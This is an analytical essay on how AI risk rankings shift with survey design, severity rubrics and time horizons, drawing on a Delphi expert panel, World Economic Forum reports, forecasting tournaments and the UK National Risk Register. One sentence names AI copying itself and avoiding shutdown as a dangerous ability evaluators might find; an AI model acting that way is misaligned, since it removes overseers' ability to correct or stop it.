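Each level from "minor" to "severe" covers a hundredfold range of financial losses. Moving up one level therefore multiplies the typical loss by about a hundred, or by a thousand for the last step. But the mean of the level numbers gives the step from "negligible" to "minor" the same weight as the step from "severe" to "catastrophic", so it is roughly an average of the logarithms of the losses.

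Two invented risks show the effect, using the typical losses assumed above:

| | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean severity | Expected loss over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 5% | 5% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 3.55 | $100.5 billion |
| Risk B | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 3.00 | $200.2 billion |

Risk A would top the study's list by mean severity and Risk B would be well below the leaders, but B has twice the expected loss. Nearly all of the loss comes from the highest severity level, where a 10% chance of losing $1 trillion adds $100 billion for A and a 20% chance adds $200 billion for B. The half of A's points at "severe" adds only $500 million.

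Ranking by mean severity is close to using a severity exponent just above 0. With these typical losses, Risk A scores higher than B only if the exponent is below about 0.16. The fictional judges who most favoured frequent small harms used an exponent of 0.9. Few readers would guess from the term "expected severity" that the calculation gives so little extra weight to disasters.

On the same assumptions, sorting by the chance of catastrophe is almost the same as sorting by expected financial loss. Dangerous capabilities would have an expected loss of about $215 billion over five years and false information about $128 billion, although their mean severities differ by only 0.05. These estimates assume that a catastrophe costs about the same whichever risk causes it. The top severity level has no upper limit, and the experts didn't estimate how far above $100 billion the losses would be. If catastrophes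 from false information cost $2 trillion on average and those from dangerous capabilities $1 trillion, false information would have the higher expected loss.

Mean severity is still defensible because it depends less on the chance of catastrophe, where the experts disagree most and have the least evidence. A regulator who wants to know which risks will almost certainly do noticeable damage by 2030 could reasonably use it. But someone dividing a budget by expected harm should look at the whole spread of points.

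The "severe" level covers anything from 100 deaths to a million. One expert argued that AI-enhanced drones had already caused between 1,000 and 100,000 additional casualties in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Both ends of that estimate fall within the "severe" level, so the mean severity would be the same whichever was correct.

### Single events and five-year totals

The survey had no separate question about frequency. Experts spread points once for each risk to cover the whole five years, so frequent small harms count heavily only if an expert adds them up.

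In the first section's example, one voice-clone fraud costs $10,000, on the border between "negligible" and "minor", while five years of such frauds cost $2.5 billion, which is "severe". The mean severity of fraud is therefore less than 2 if experts take the question to be about one fraud, and 4 if they take it to be about all the frauds in five years. The pandemic in the same example has a 0.15% chance of happening within five years and otherwise does no harm, so its mean severity is 1.006 on either reading. That is almost at the bottom of the scale, although the pandemic's expected loss over the period is $1.5 billion, more than half of fraud's.

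The team seems to have been thinking of total damage. The first version of its rubric set the minimum for a catastrophe at $10 billion. Six experts tested the survey while thinking aloud, and their comments suggested that this was too low. Some estimates already put damage from certain risks above $10 billion a year. Saeri and colleagues raised the minimum to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion.

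This left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, such as the $20 billion power-grid attack in the first section. One participant asked what to do with a loss in that range. The team had considered adding a level but decided that it would make the survey harder without improving the answers much. In *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, a set of slides for the US standards agency NIST, Thompson extends "severe" to $100 billion and notes that ambiguous cases are rounded down. The experts' rubric, however, still had the gap. With the typical losses assumed above, an expert who expected a $50 billion loss would add either $1 billion or $1 trillion to the calculation, depending on whether they chose the level below or above the gap.

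Several participants added up small harms. They divided the $100 billion by five and treated $20 billion a year as the threshold for a catastrophe. One wrote that AI financial scams had already passed it, and another wrote the same about cyberattacks involving AI. On that view, current losses would amount to a catastrophe if they continued. Other participants thought of single events. One gave a 5% chance of severe harm from fraud, picturing a criminal who tricks an employee with access to a hospital system or power grid.

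The panel as a whole can't have accepted the first view of fraud. If it had, nearly all the points for fraud would be on "catastrophic" and its mean severity would be close to 5. Fraud isn't in the top five, so its mean is at most 3.44.

Adding up damage also makes the lower levels almost unusable, because any widely used technology will cause more than $10,000 of damage worldwide in five years. One expert pointed out that a lawyer who submits a court brief with invented citations could easily cost a client $10,000, and concluded that overreliance on AI could hardly be negligible. Experts therefore give higher levels the points they might have given to "negligible", and a risk with many small incidents gets a higher mean than a rare but much worse one.

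The ambiguity weakens one of the study's main conclusions. The survey found at least a 10% chance of catastrophe for 18 of the 24 risks, and Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-management frameworks would treat such a chance over five years as intolerable. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), Neil Thompson, a co-author of the study, compares the figures with nuclear power and aviation. The comparison is apt if the experts were thinking of a million deaths. But the published percentages combine such deaths with five years of ordinary fraud adding up to $100 billion, which is a different kind of problem from the accidents a nuclear regulator worries about.

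### Harm caused by AI and harm that would happen anyway

The question also did not specify what to compare the harm with. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, summarised the study on an online forum, a reader, Vasco Grilo, asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all sources of risk, not just AI. Grilo suggested that if they hardly changed, AI might not have increased the risks, and experts might merely associate AI with them because it is becoming part of almost everything.

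This is a serious problem for risks that existed before AI. Suppose cybercriminals who use AI in most of their attacks steal $120 billion over five years, and would have stolen $100 billion without it. An expert who counts every attack involving AI might report a catastrophe, while one who counts only the extra damage would report $20 billion, which again falls in the gap between levels.

A participant in the study raised the same question about unequal performance across groups. Doctors use a statistical formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups, whose members then miss out on transplants and may die waiting. The participant asked whether to count all of those deaths or to compare them with what would have happened without the formula, since the alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance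 doesn't cover.

Another participant applied the rubric to jobs. If AI puts a million software engineers who each earn $100,000 out of work for a year, the loss is $100 billion and counts as a catastrophe, even if society becomes richer overall. The survey covered harms, not net effects, so this answer is valid, but few readers would expect a "catastrophic outcome" to include such a loss.

Grilo's suggestion is less convincing for risks that couldn't exist without AI, such as misaligned systems or a race between AI developers. For the other risks, it would have helped to ask experts a second question about the same harms in a world without further AI progress. The mitigation scenario can't replace that question, because it removes only the harm that experts think affordable measures would prevent.

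### What mitigation does to the order

With pragmatic mitigations, every risk's mean severity fell by 0.36 to 0.53. The ranking by chance of catastrophe changed considerably. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and environmental harm were all at about 12%, followed by power centralization and inequality at 11%. Competitive dynamics fell from 17% to 7%, below misaligned AI at 9%.

Saeri and colleagues offer three explanations for why the chance of catastrophe fell most for some of the risks where it was high. The experts may consider those risks easier to reduce, they may believe that work on them has already begun, or the chance of catastrophe may have fallen more because it started higher. A higher starting point can't fully explain the drop for competitive dynamics. Its chance of catastrophe fell by about 60%, while that of dangerous capabilities and weapons started higher but fell by only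 about 45%. The experts apparently believe that a modest effort could calm a race between developers. One expert proposed that the companies set up a jointly owned insurer, which would set minimum safety standards and police its members.

An official could use these figures to prepare for the risk that remains after the easy measures, which would put the focus on environmental harm, or to find where affordable measures would achieve most, which would put it on competitive dynamics. The figure for environmental harm comes from only 34 raters. The study didn't assess what any measure would cost or how well it would work, so it can't settle the choice.

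### Overlapping risks

The two risks with the highest chance of catastrophe have overlapping definitions. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon would count as both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". If the two risks were combined, their chance of catastrophe could range from 21.5%, if every weapons catastrophe is also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, to 42.5%, if they never coincide.

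The list also mixes causes with effects, and experts scored the causes differently. One gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to races and unsafe products, which then do the damage. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because other entries already covered its consequences. Causes would rank higher if everyone had taken the first approach, and competitive dynamics might not be in the top five if everyone had taken the second.

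For the same reason, nobody can work out the overall chance of an AI catastrophe from the 24 figures. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they all described the same event. The press release warns readers not to combine the figures.

### Where the experts agreed

The team set a formal test for consensus but applied it only to other parts of the survey, in which experts used a five-point scale to rate how vulnerable various groups were to each risk and how responsible those groups were for dealing with it. Under the paper's main definition, at least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it. A supplement gives the second figure as more than 50%. For example, if 92 of 100 experts answer 3, 4 or 5, including 55 who answer 4, the answers meet the supplement's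 definition but not the main one.

Experts agreed most about extreme cases. They reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The consensus test doesn't explain this gap, because it allows answers on three of the five points when the median is in the middle of the scale and only two when it is at the top.

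For severity, the team reported average distributions and applied no consensus test. A standard test would be a poor fit for answers that spread 100 points over five levels, but an average can hide deep disagreement. The average chance of catastrophe is 20% if every expert gives it 20%, but also if one in five is certain of it and the others see no chance.

The intervals suggest that the real panel was closer to a split than to agreement. For dangerous capabilities, the interval of 16.9% to 26.4% implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 26 percentage points, if all 120 experts in the field answered, which is larger than the average of 21.5%. Since no answer can be below zero, many experts must have answered well below the average and a smaller number far above it. The median is probably well below 21.5%, and ranking by medians could change the order of the risks.

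Saeri and colleagues say that experts "diverge sharply" over the chance of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record, and that Delphi exposes such disagreements without resolving them. They suggest adversarial collaboration as a next step, in which people with opposing views design a study together. That could help with disagreements about facts, but it would help less if some experts are adding up small losses while others are imagining a single disaster, a problem that a clearer question would fix more easily.

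### How far to trust the probabilities

People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that experts may be especially worried about the fields they work in. The question about top concerns provides a partial check on experts' bias toward their own fields, because they could choose risks outside them. Weapons, power centralization and dangerous capabilities stayed in the top five, but competitive dynamics and false information did not. The same volunteers answered both questions, so comparing the answers can't show whether volunteers worry more than other experts.

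The team also concedes that its experts are not trained forecasters, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate predictions. The team replies that a generalist wouldn't know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart, which is a reasonable defence of the ranking. It adds that the panel's estimates are broadly consistent with those on forecasting platforms, "within an order of magnitude". This offers little support for the probabilities, because an estimate ten times lower would put dangerous capabilities at about 2%, far below the study's reference level of 10%.

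Saeri and colleagues say their rubric may be uneven. For example, it puts permanent authoritarian rule on the same level as a million deaths, but that outcome might belong with more than 100 million. They drew on the best existing scales they could find and suggest a separate Delphi study to agree on a better one. Until then, the comparison between power centralization and weapons depends partly on where the rubric places authoritarian rule. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to the definitions could move individual risks across the 10% line.

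The ranking by chance of catastrophe is probably more reliable than the percentages, at least where the gaps are wide, because a bias that raised every expert's estimates in the same proportion would not change the order. Dangerous capabilities and weapons rank well above false information on this measure, though even there the intervals overlap slightly. The top three risks by mean severity are not separated by such wide gaps and are best treated as tied.

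## How the time horizon changes the ranking

The Delphi panel answered for a single period of five years. A different period can reorder a list of risks even if nobody changes their mind about any of them. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) surveyed over 1,300 people from business, universities, government and civil society about 33 global risks in August and September 2025. They ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk.

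### Two years or ten

The Forum, a Swiss foundation best known for its annual meeting in Davos, asked respondents to "estimate the likely impact (severity)" of each risk over both periods. They answered on a scale from 1 (low) to 7 (high) and were meant to consider effects on populations, the economy and the environment worldwide. The Forum then ranked the risks by the simple average of the ratings. About 1,100 people rated at least one risk.

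| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation (sanctions, tariffs and the like) | 1 | 19 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| State-based armed conflict | 5 | 12 |
| Inflation | 21 | 31 |
| Biodiversity loss and ecosystem collapse | 26 | 2 |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28 | 20 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |

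The ranks exaggerate some of these movements. The Forum's chart of the averages covers only about half of the seven-point scale, so neighbouring risks are typically a tenth of a point apart or less. Biodiversity loss climbed one place fewer than AI, but its average rating rose more.

"Likely impact (severity)" could mean the harm if the risk occurs, the harm weighted by its probability, or the most probable amount of harm. An engineered pandemic that would cost $1 trillion should score 7 on the first reading over any time horizon. It should score 1 on the third reading over ten years, because the most probable number of such pandemics in that period is zero.

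Many respondents seem to have considered probability in their ratings. Biological, chemical and nuclear hazards were seven places below inflation in the two-year ranking, though few people would think inflation was worse if both happened. But nobody can tell how much of each average reflects probability and how much reflects harm.

The Forum offers two explanations for AI's low rank on the two-year list. Respondents may consider the harms distant, or they may count them under other headings, such as armed conflict or misinformation. Overlapping headings can't fully explain the low rank, because the ten-year list has the same overlap and AI still ranks fifth there, directly below misinformation.

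Respondents were also asked which one risk was most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026. AI ranked 8th on this question, compared with 30th over two years and 5th over ten. It probably ranks higher over one year than over two because the answers were counted differently. Only 4% of respondents, about 50 people, chose AI for 2026, but that was enough to put it eighth, however unlikely everyone else thought an AI crisis was. An average over all respondents gives such a minority much less influence.

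### How the survey lost its likelihood question

The Forum used to ask about likelihood separately from impact, so readers could see both judgments and decide how to combine them. For the 2021 edition, according to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development think tank, respondents judged how likely each risk was over the next decade and how severe its impact would be if it occurred. Failure to act on climate change ranked first for impact and second for likelihood.

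The World Economic Forum dropped the likelihood question from its next survey, run in autumn 2021. Its *Global Risks Report 2022* (2022) describes the replacement. Respondents chose nine risks and ranked them by the damage they could do within ten years. A first place earned nine points, a second place eight, and so on. This is a truncated Borda count, since any risk outside a respondent's nine gets no points. Respondents also estimated when each risk would become a critical threat, choosing from up to two years, two to five years, or five to ten years.

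The Forum said it used a ranking because people could answer "with more confidence" than on the old scale from 1 to 5. It gave no specific reason for dropping likelihood, only a general wish to adopt new approaches to risk analysis. A year later, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2023* (2023) returned to a rating scale, now from 1 to 7, with the current wording and the two periods, but still left out likelihood.

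A single question keeps the survey shorter. Rating 33 risks over two periods already takes 66 answers, and separate ratings of likelihood would add dozens more. But the Forum could give each respondent fewer risks to rate, as it does in another part of the survey, where people see ten chosen at random.

### Why "at least once" favours rare events

A respondent who does think about probability has to work out how it grows with time. If an event has the same chance p every year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one occurrence in T years is:

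P = 1 − (1 − p)^T

The table applies this to two invented hazards.

| | Hazard A | Hazard B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance in one year | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| At least once in two years | 75% | 10% | 7.7 |
| At least once in five years | 97% | 23% | 4.3 |
| At least once in ten years | 99.9% | 40% | 2.5 |
| Expected number in ten years | 5 | 0.5 | 10 |

As the period gets longer, B's probability of occurring at least once gets closer to A's, because A's can't exceed 100%. The number of occurrences has no such limit, and A remains ten times as frequent.

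With constant rates, A always ranks above B on probability alone, but the order can change once an analyst multiplies by severity. Suppose each occurrence of A costs $1 billion and each occurrence of B costs $5 billion. Over two years, probability times severity gives $750 million for A and about $490 million for B. Over ten years it gives $1 billion for A and $2 billion for B, so B comes first. But the true expected losses over ten years are $5 billion for A and $2.5 billion for B. The analyst has counted only the first of A's five expected occurrences.

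Panels can correct for this by asking judges how many times the event will happen, or by converting each answer P, the chance over T years, to a yearly chance with p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). A 10% chance over five years becomes 2.1% a year. The conversion works poorly for answers near 100%. Few judges can feel the difference between 99% and 99.9%, but over ten years those answers imply yearly chances of 37% and 50%.

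The problem nearly disappears for rare disasters. In the first section's example, the power-grid attack is 67 times as frequent as the engineered pandemic, and it is still 61 times as likely to happen at least once in ten years. The question's format therefore matters most when a list mixes everyday harms with rare ones, as most lists of AI risks do.

### Hazards that grow

A longer period can also change the ranking for a better reason, because some hazards are growing. Suppose one hazard has a steady 1% chance of happening each year, while another starts at 0.2% and grows by half every year, as a danger might if it depends on how capable AI systems are. Over two years, the growing hazard has a 0.5% chance of happening and the steady one 2%. Over five years, the growing hazard has a 2.6% chance and the steady one 4.9%. The growing hazard's cumulative chance overtakes the steady one's in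 the eighth year, and over ten years it is about twice as high, at 21% against 9.6%.

If the steady hazard and the growing hazard would do the same damage, a panel with a five-year horizon should rank the steady one first, and a panel with a ten-year horizon should rank the growing one first. An organiser can avoid choosing a single horizon by asking judges how likely each hazard is to occur by several different dates. The answers also show whether a judge thinks a hazard is growing.

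Some analysts also discount later harms, dividing a loss t years away by (1 + r)^t. At a rate r of 3% a year, a loss in ten years counts for 74% of the same loss today, and one in 2100 for about 11%. This makes sense for money, because $74 invested at 3% grows to $100 in ten years. It is more doubtful for deaths, since a person who dies in 2100 loses as much as one who dies now. The choice of rate can decide the ranking over a century but matters little over a decade. In the example, it would take a rate of about 30% a year to rank the steady hazard first again.

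An official may also rank a distant harm lower because there is still time to prepare. Whether there is enough time depends on how long the preparation takes. A harm that is ten years away but needs twelve years of preparation is already urgent.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Past records can't show how fast a new hazard will grow, so organisers have to rely on forecasts. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. About half were experts on particular risks, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they answered 59 questions, first alone and then in separate online groups for experts and superforecasters. They typically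 spent dozens of hours on the questions and had incentives to take the task seriously.

For the period to 2100, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause and a 6% chance of human extinction, according to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The gap was proportionally wider for AI. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* cites figures from *The Economist* in which AI experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe at 12% and of extinction at 3%, while superforecasters put them at 2.1% and 0.38%.

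Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had an incentive to share their best arguments. They found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. They suggest that forecasters look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to prove them wrong.

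That may be so, but anyone who believes a hazard is growing will also give low numbers for the near future and high ones for later. An unbiased judge would rate the growing hazard in the example above a quarter as likely as the steady one over two years and twice as likely over ten. They also found that the same worried participants overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be, which is better evidence for their explanation.

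The early results don't show which group to trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall on the 38 short-term questions that had answers by mid-2025. Even if one group had done clearly better, its forecasts for 2100 might not be more accurate.

### Do sceptics expect no disaster, or a later one?

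In spring 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) treats the project as a test of adversarial collaboration. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 concerned participants were experts recommended by the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks both groups read, debated and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

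An online summary by the Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
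| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group's forecast fell from 25% to 20%, partly for reasons other than the sceptics' arguments. Of the six members who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap between the groups.

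The last row suggests that both groups expect serious trouble but disagree about when. The concerned group's figure is about 170 times the sceptics' for 2100, but only a third higher over 1,000 years. Some of this agreement may come from the broader definition used in the 1,000-year question. The forecast for 2100 covered extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The 1,000-year forecast also included a halving of the population and a fall in human well-being below 4 on a scale of 10.

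A constant yearly hazard that added up to 30% over a thousand years would reach about 2.7% by 2100. The sceptics gave extinction or collapse a 0.12% chance by then, less than a twentieth of that figure. So either they think extinction or collapse would be a very small share of the bad outcomes, or they expect most of the danger to come after 2100. Their median date of 2450 for the displacement of humans supports the second explanation, though it doesn't rule out the first.

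Timing can't explain all of the disagreement. Both groups think AI will probably surpass people at most economically useful thinking this century. They disagree about how often such systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. The groups seem to differ mostly about when AI would cause severe harm in general, but they may still disagree about whether it would cause extinction at all.

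A sceptic who expects the danger after 2100 would put AI low on a ten-year list but could put it near the top of a thousand-year list. Discounting would again widen the gap between sceptics and people who expect the danger sooner, because at 3% a year, a disaster in 2450 counts for less than a hundred-thousandth of the same disaster in 2045.

Some sceptics, however, thought the difference in probabilities hardly mattered for policy. One considered a 1% risk high. Another wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. On that view, AI belongs at the top of the list once its risk passes some threshold, whatever the exact probability.

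The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by about 1.2 points. A few more years of evidence will therefore probably not produce an agreed long-term ranking.

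### Newer forecasts from LEAP

The institute also covers shorter periods in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty.

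In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, forecasters estimated the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. They gave estimates for a world in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and for one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans by then. The first three columns of figures show the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the last three convert them into approximate yearly chances.

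| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Per year to 2030 | Per year, 2031–2050 | Per year, 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The cumulative probabilities rise with time, but the yearly probabilities do not keep growing. With slow progress, the yearly probability peaks between 2031 and 2050. With rapid progress, it is highest before 2030 and halves after 2050, perhaps because experts think a society that survives that long will have learned to manage the technology. Asking experts only about 2100 would miss this pattern, as would asking only about 2030, since nine-tenths of the cumulative probability in the rapid scenario comes later.

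The speed of progress also affects AI's place among other threats. The institute divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by their probability of a catastrophe from any cause. For the median expert, AI accounts for about two-thirds of the total risk by 2100 if progress is rapid, but about 30% if it is slow. Two experts with the same view of each scenario could therefore disagree about whether AI is the greatest threat because they expect different rates of progress.

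Superforecasters gave higher odds than experts for a smaller AI disaster, reversing the usual gap between the two groups. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. In the tournament, superforecasters were far less worried than experts about AI wiping out much of humanity. The two results are compatible if superforecasters mainly doubt the most extreme outcomes, although the exercises took place four years apart.

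If such an event happens, both groups see a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031 and an even chance that it comes by 2035. Multiplying the experts' medians gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035. The Delphi panel's average for a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone was 21.5% by late 2030, which is more than the 16% even though the Delphi threshold for deaths was far higher. Part of the difference may come from comparing an average with medians, and part from Delphi participants who added up small losses, whereas the LEAP question was about a single event.

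LEAP also has forecasts for cyber-enabled crime, which is common enough to measure. Victims reported nearly $21 billion of losses from it to the FBI in 2025, twice the figure for 2022. The median expert expects $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. With estimates for the years that have no published forecast, losses from 2026 to 2030 total about $170 billion in the slow case and $240 billion in the rapid one. Multiplying the 2025 figure by five would give only $105 billion. These totals include crimes that don't involve AI, but they show how much a constant rate can understate even a frequent harm within five years.

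LEAP's organisers can see whether panelists' opinions change as AI does, but the panelists don't go through a long debate like the one in the tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the eighth wave, in 2026, was the first to return to an earlier question, about AI's effect on society by 2040.

### Did the panels of 2025 expect harms too late?

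The Delphi experts and the Forum's respondents answered in the second half of 2025, before a year of very fast progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

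Some of the misses were large. In 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. In late 2024 the median forecast of more than a thousand AI researchers was that AI wouldn't solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to a Millennium Prize problem. The LEAP experts had come closer, but their median forecast was still only a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040.

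Forecasts for 2025 alone were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast was nearly exact for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and fairly close on several other tests. The exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. This is worrying for a risk panel because hacking is one of the abilities it most needs to predict.

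Faster progress brings some harms forward more than others. Most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and Todd agrees they were right. Harms that require millions of people to change how they work, such as mass unemployment or overreliance on AI, can lag well behind the technology, while a cyberattack requires only a capable model and a few people who misuse it. The 2025 panels are therefore more likely to have overestimated the time until cyberattacks than the time until job losses.

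Such an error could reverse the order of the growing and steady hazards from earlier in this section. If the growing hazard is two years ahead of schedule, its danger in the first year is what the panel expected in the third, and its chance of happening within five years rises from 2.6% to 5.8%. The steady hazard stays at 4.9% and drops to second place.

The Delphi percentages shouldn't necessarily all go up. Forecasters can misjudge the level of a risk as well as its timing, and the percentages may have been too high for other reasons, such as the choice of panelists. The record of capability forecasts also can't settle the dispute between the sceptics and the concerned. Both groups said in 2023 that progress in many AI abilities would do little to change their minds about 2100, so a sceptic can accept everything in Todd's comparison and still consider extinction very unlikely.

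The record is more useful for a ranking over the next five years. It is a good reason for an organiser to ask the panel again every year, and to first check the risks that depend most on what the newest models can do.

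## The UK's national risk register

The British government regularly reassesses the country's risks to decide which emergencies to prepare for. It records them in a risk register, where each risk has one score for likelihood and one for impact. The full register, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified. The government published the public version, *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. It contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government's introduction for new readers, plots them on a grid.

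On that grid, cyberattacks have a "moderate" impact and a 5–25% chance of happening within two years. Both scores are for a single imagined attack that officials chose to represent cyberattacks in general.

### How a cyberattack gets its place on the grid

Officials in the government department responsible for each risk first write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. A House of Lords committee examined the system during the Covid-19 pandemic, and its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), calls the scenario a subjective judgement, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. Every department must write one because the government might otherwise compare the best case of one risk with the worst case of another, according to Cabinet Office guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry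 (2024).

The department then estimates how likely the scenario is. It can use records and models for floods. For attacks, assessors in 2019 weighed the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*. That report draws on a review the government commissioned in 2021. The estimate falls into one of five published bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% or above 25%. Each boundary is five times the previous one, although the Lords report describes each step as a tenfold increase.

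The bands cover two years for malicious risks and five years for all others because, according to the government, malicious threats can change much more quickly. This makes the grid's columns harder to compare. A flood and a cyberattack that each have a 2% chance per year fall in different columns, since the flood has a 9.6% chance over five years and the attack a 4% chance over two. Cyberattacks and a pandemic are both in the 5–25% column, but that range is equivalent to roughly 3–13% a year for the attack and 1–6% for the pandemic.

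Officials score impact from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic). They consider harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The overall score depends mainly on the most severe consequences, but the guide gives no formula for it and no figures for the levels. The 2020 register did give figures, as rough indicators rather than strict criteria. The last column of this table shows the highest cost at each level divided by the highest number of deaths.

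| Level in 2020 | Economic cost | Deaths in the UK | Implied cost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Under £10 million | 1–8 | £1.25 million |
| B | £10–100 million | 9–40 | £2.5 million |
| C | £100 million–£1 billion | 41–200 | £5 million |
| D | £1–10 billion | 201–1,000 | £10 million |
| E | Over £10 billion | Over 1,000 | No upper limit |

Costs rise tenfold from one level to the next and deaths about fivefold, so the amount of money treated as equivalent to one death roughly doubles at each step. As in the Delphi study's rubric, this exchange rate changes with scale even though nobody decided that it should. The top level also has no upper limit, so a disaster that kills 1,001 people gets the same score as one that kills 200,000.

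Experts from outside the department then challenge the result. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes independently chaired panels of technical and scientific experts from government, industry, universities, charities and local organisations. The department remains responsible for the assessments.

Finally, the risk goes on a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood and impact levels. Cyberattacks share their cell with six other risks. "Digital resilience failure", a new entry that draws on the global IT outage of July 2024, has the same likelihood level as cyberattacks, but its impact is one level higher, at "significant". A national power outage has a "catastrophic" impact but is less likely, at 1–5%.

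### What one scenario leaves out

Cyberattacks range from small and frequent to rare and disastrous. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a lecture reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. An extreme attack might black out the country, but none of these did.

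Suppose AI-enabled attacks come in three forms. In the table, the number of incidents for the mildest form comes from Horne, and all other figures are invented. The impact scores are based on the 2020 money levels.

| Form of attack | Frequency per year | Loss each time | Chance within two years | Place on the grid | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator loses some systems for days | 200 | £1 million | Almost 100% | Above 25%, minor | £200 million |
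| A whole sector stops for a week | 0.05 | £500 million | 10% | 5–25%, moderate | £25 million |
| National blackout | 0.004 | £50 billion | 0.8% | 0.2–1%, catastrophic | £200 million |

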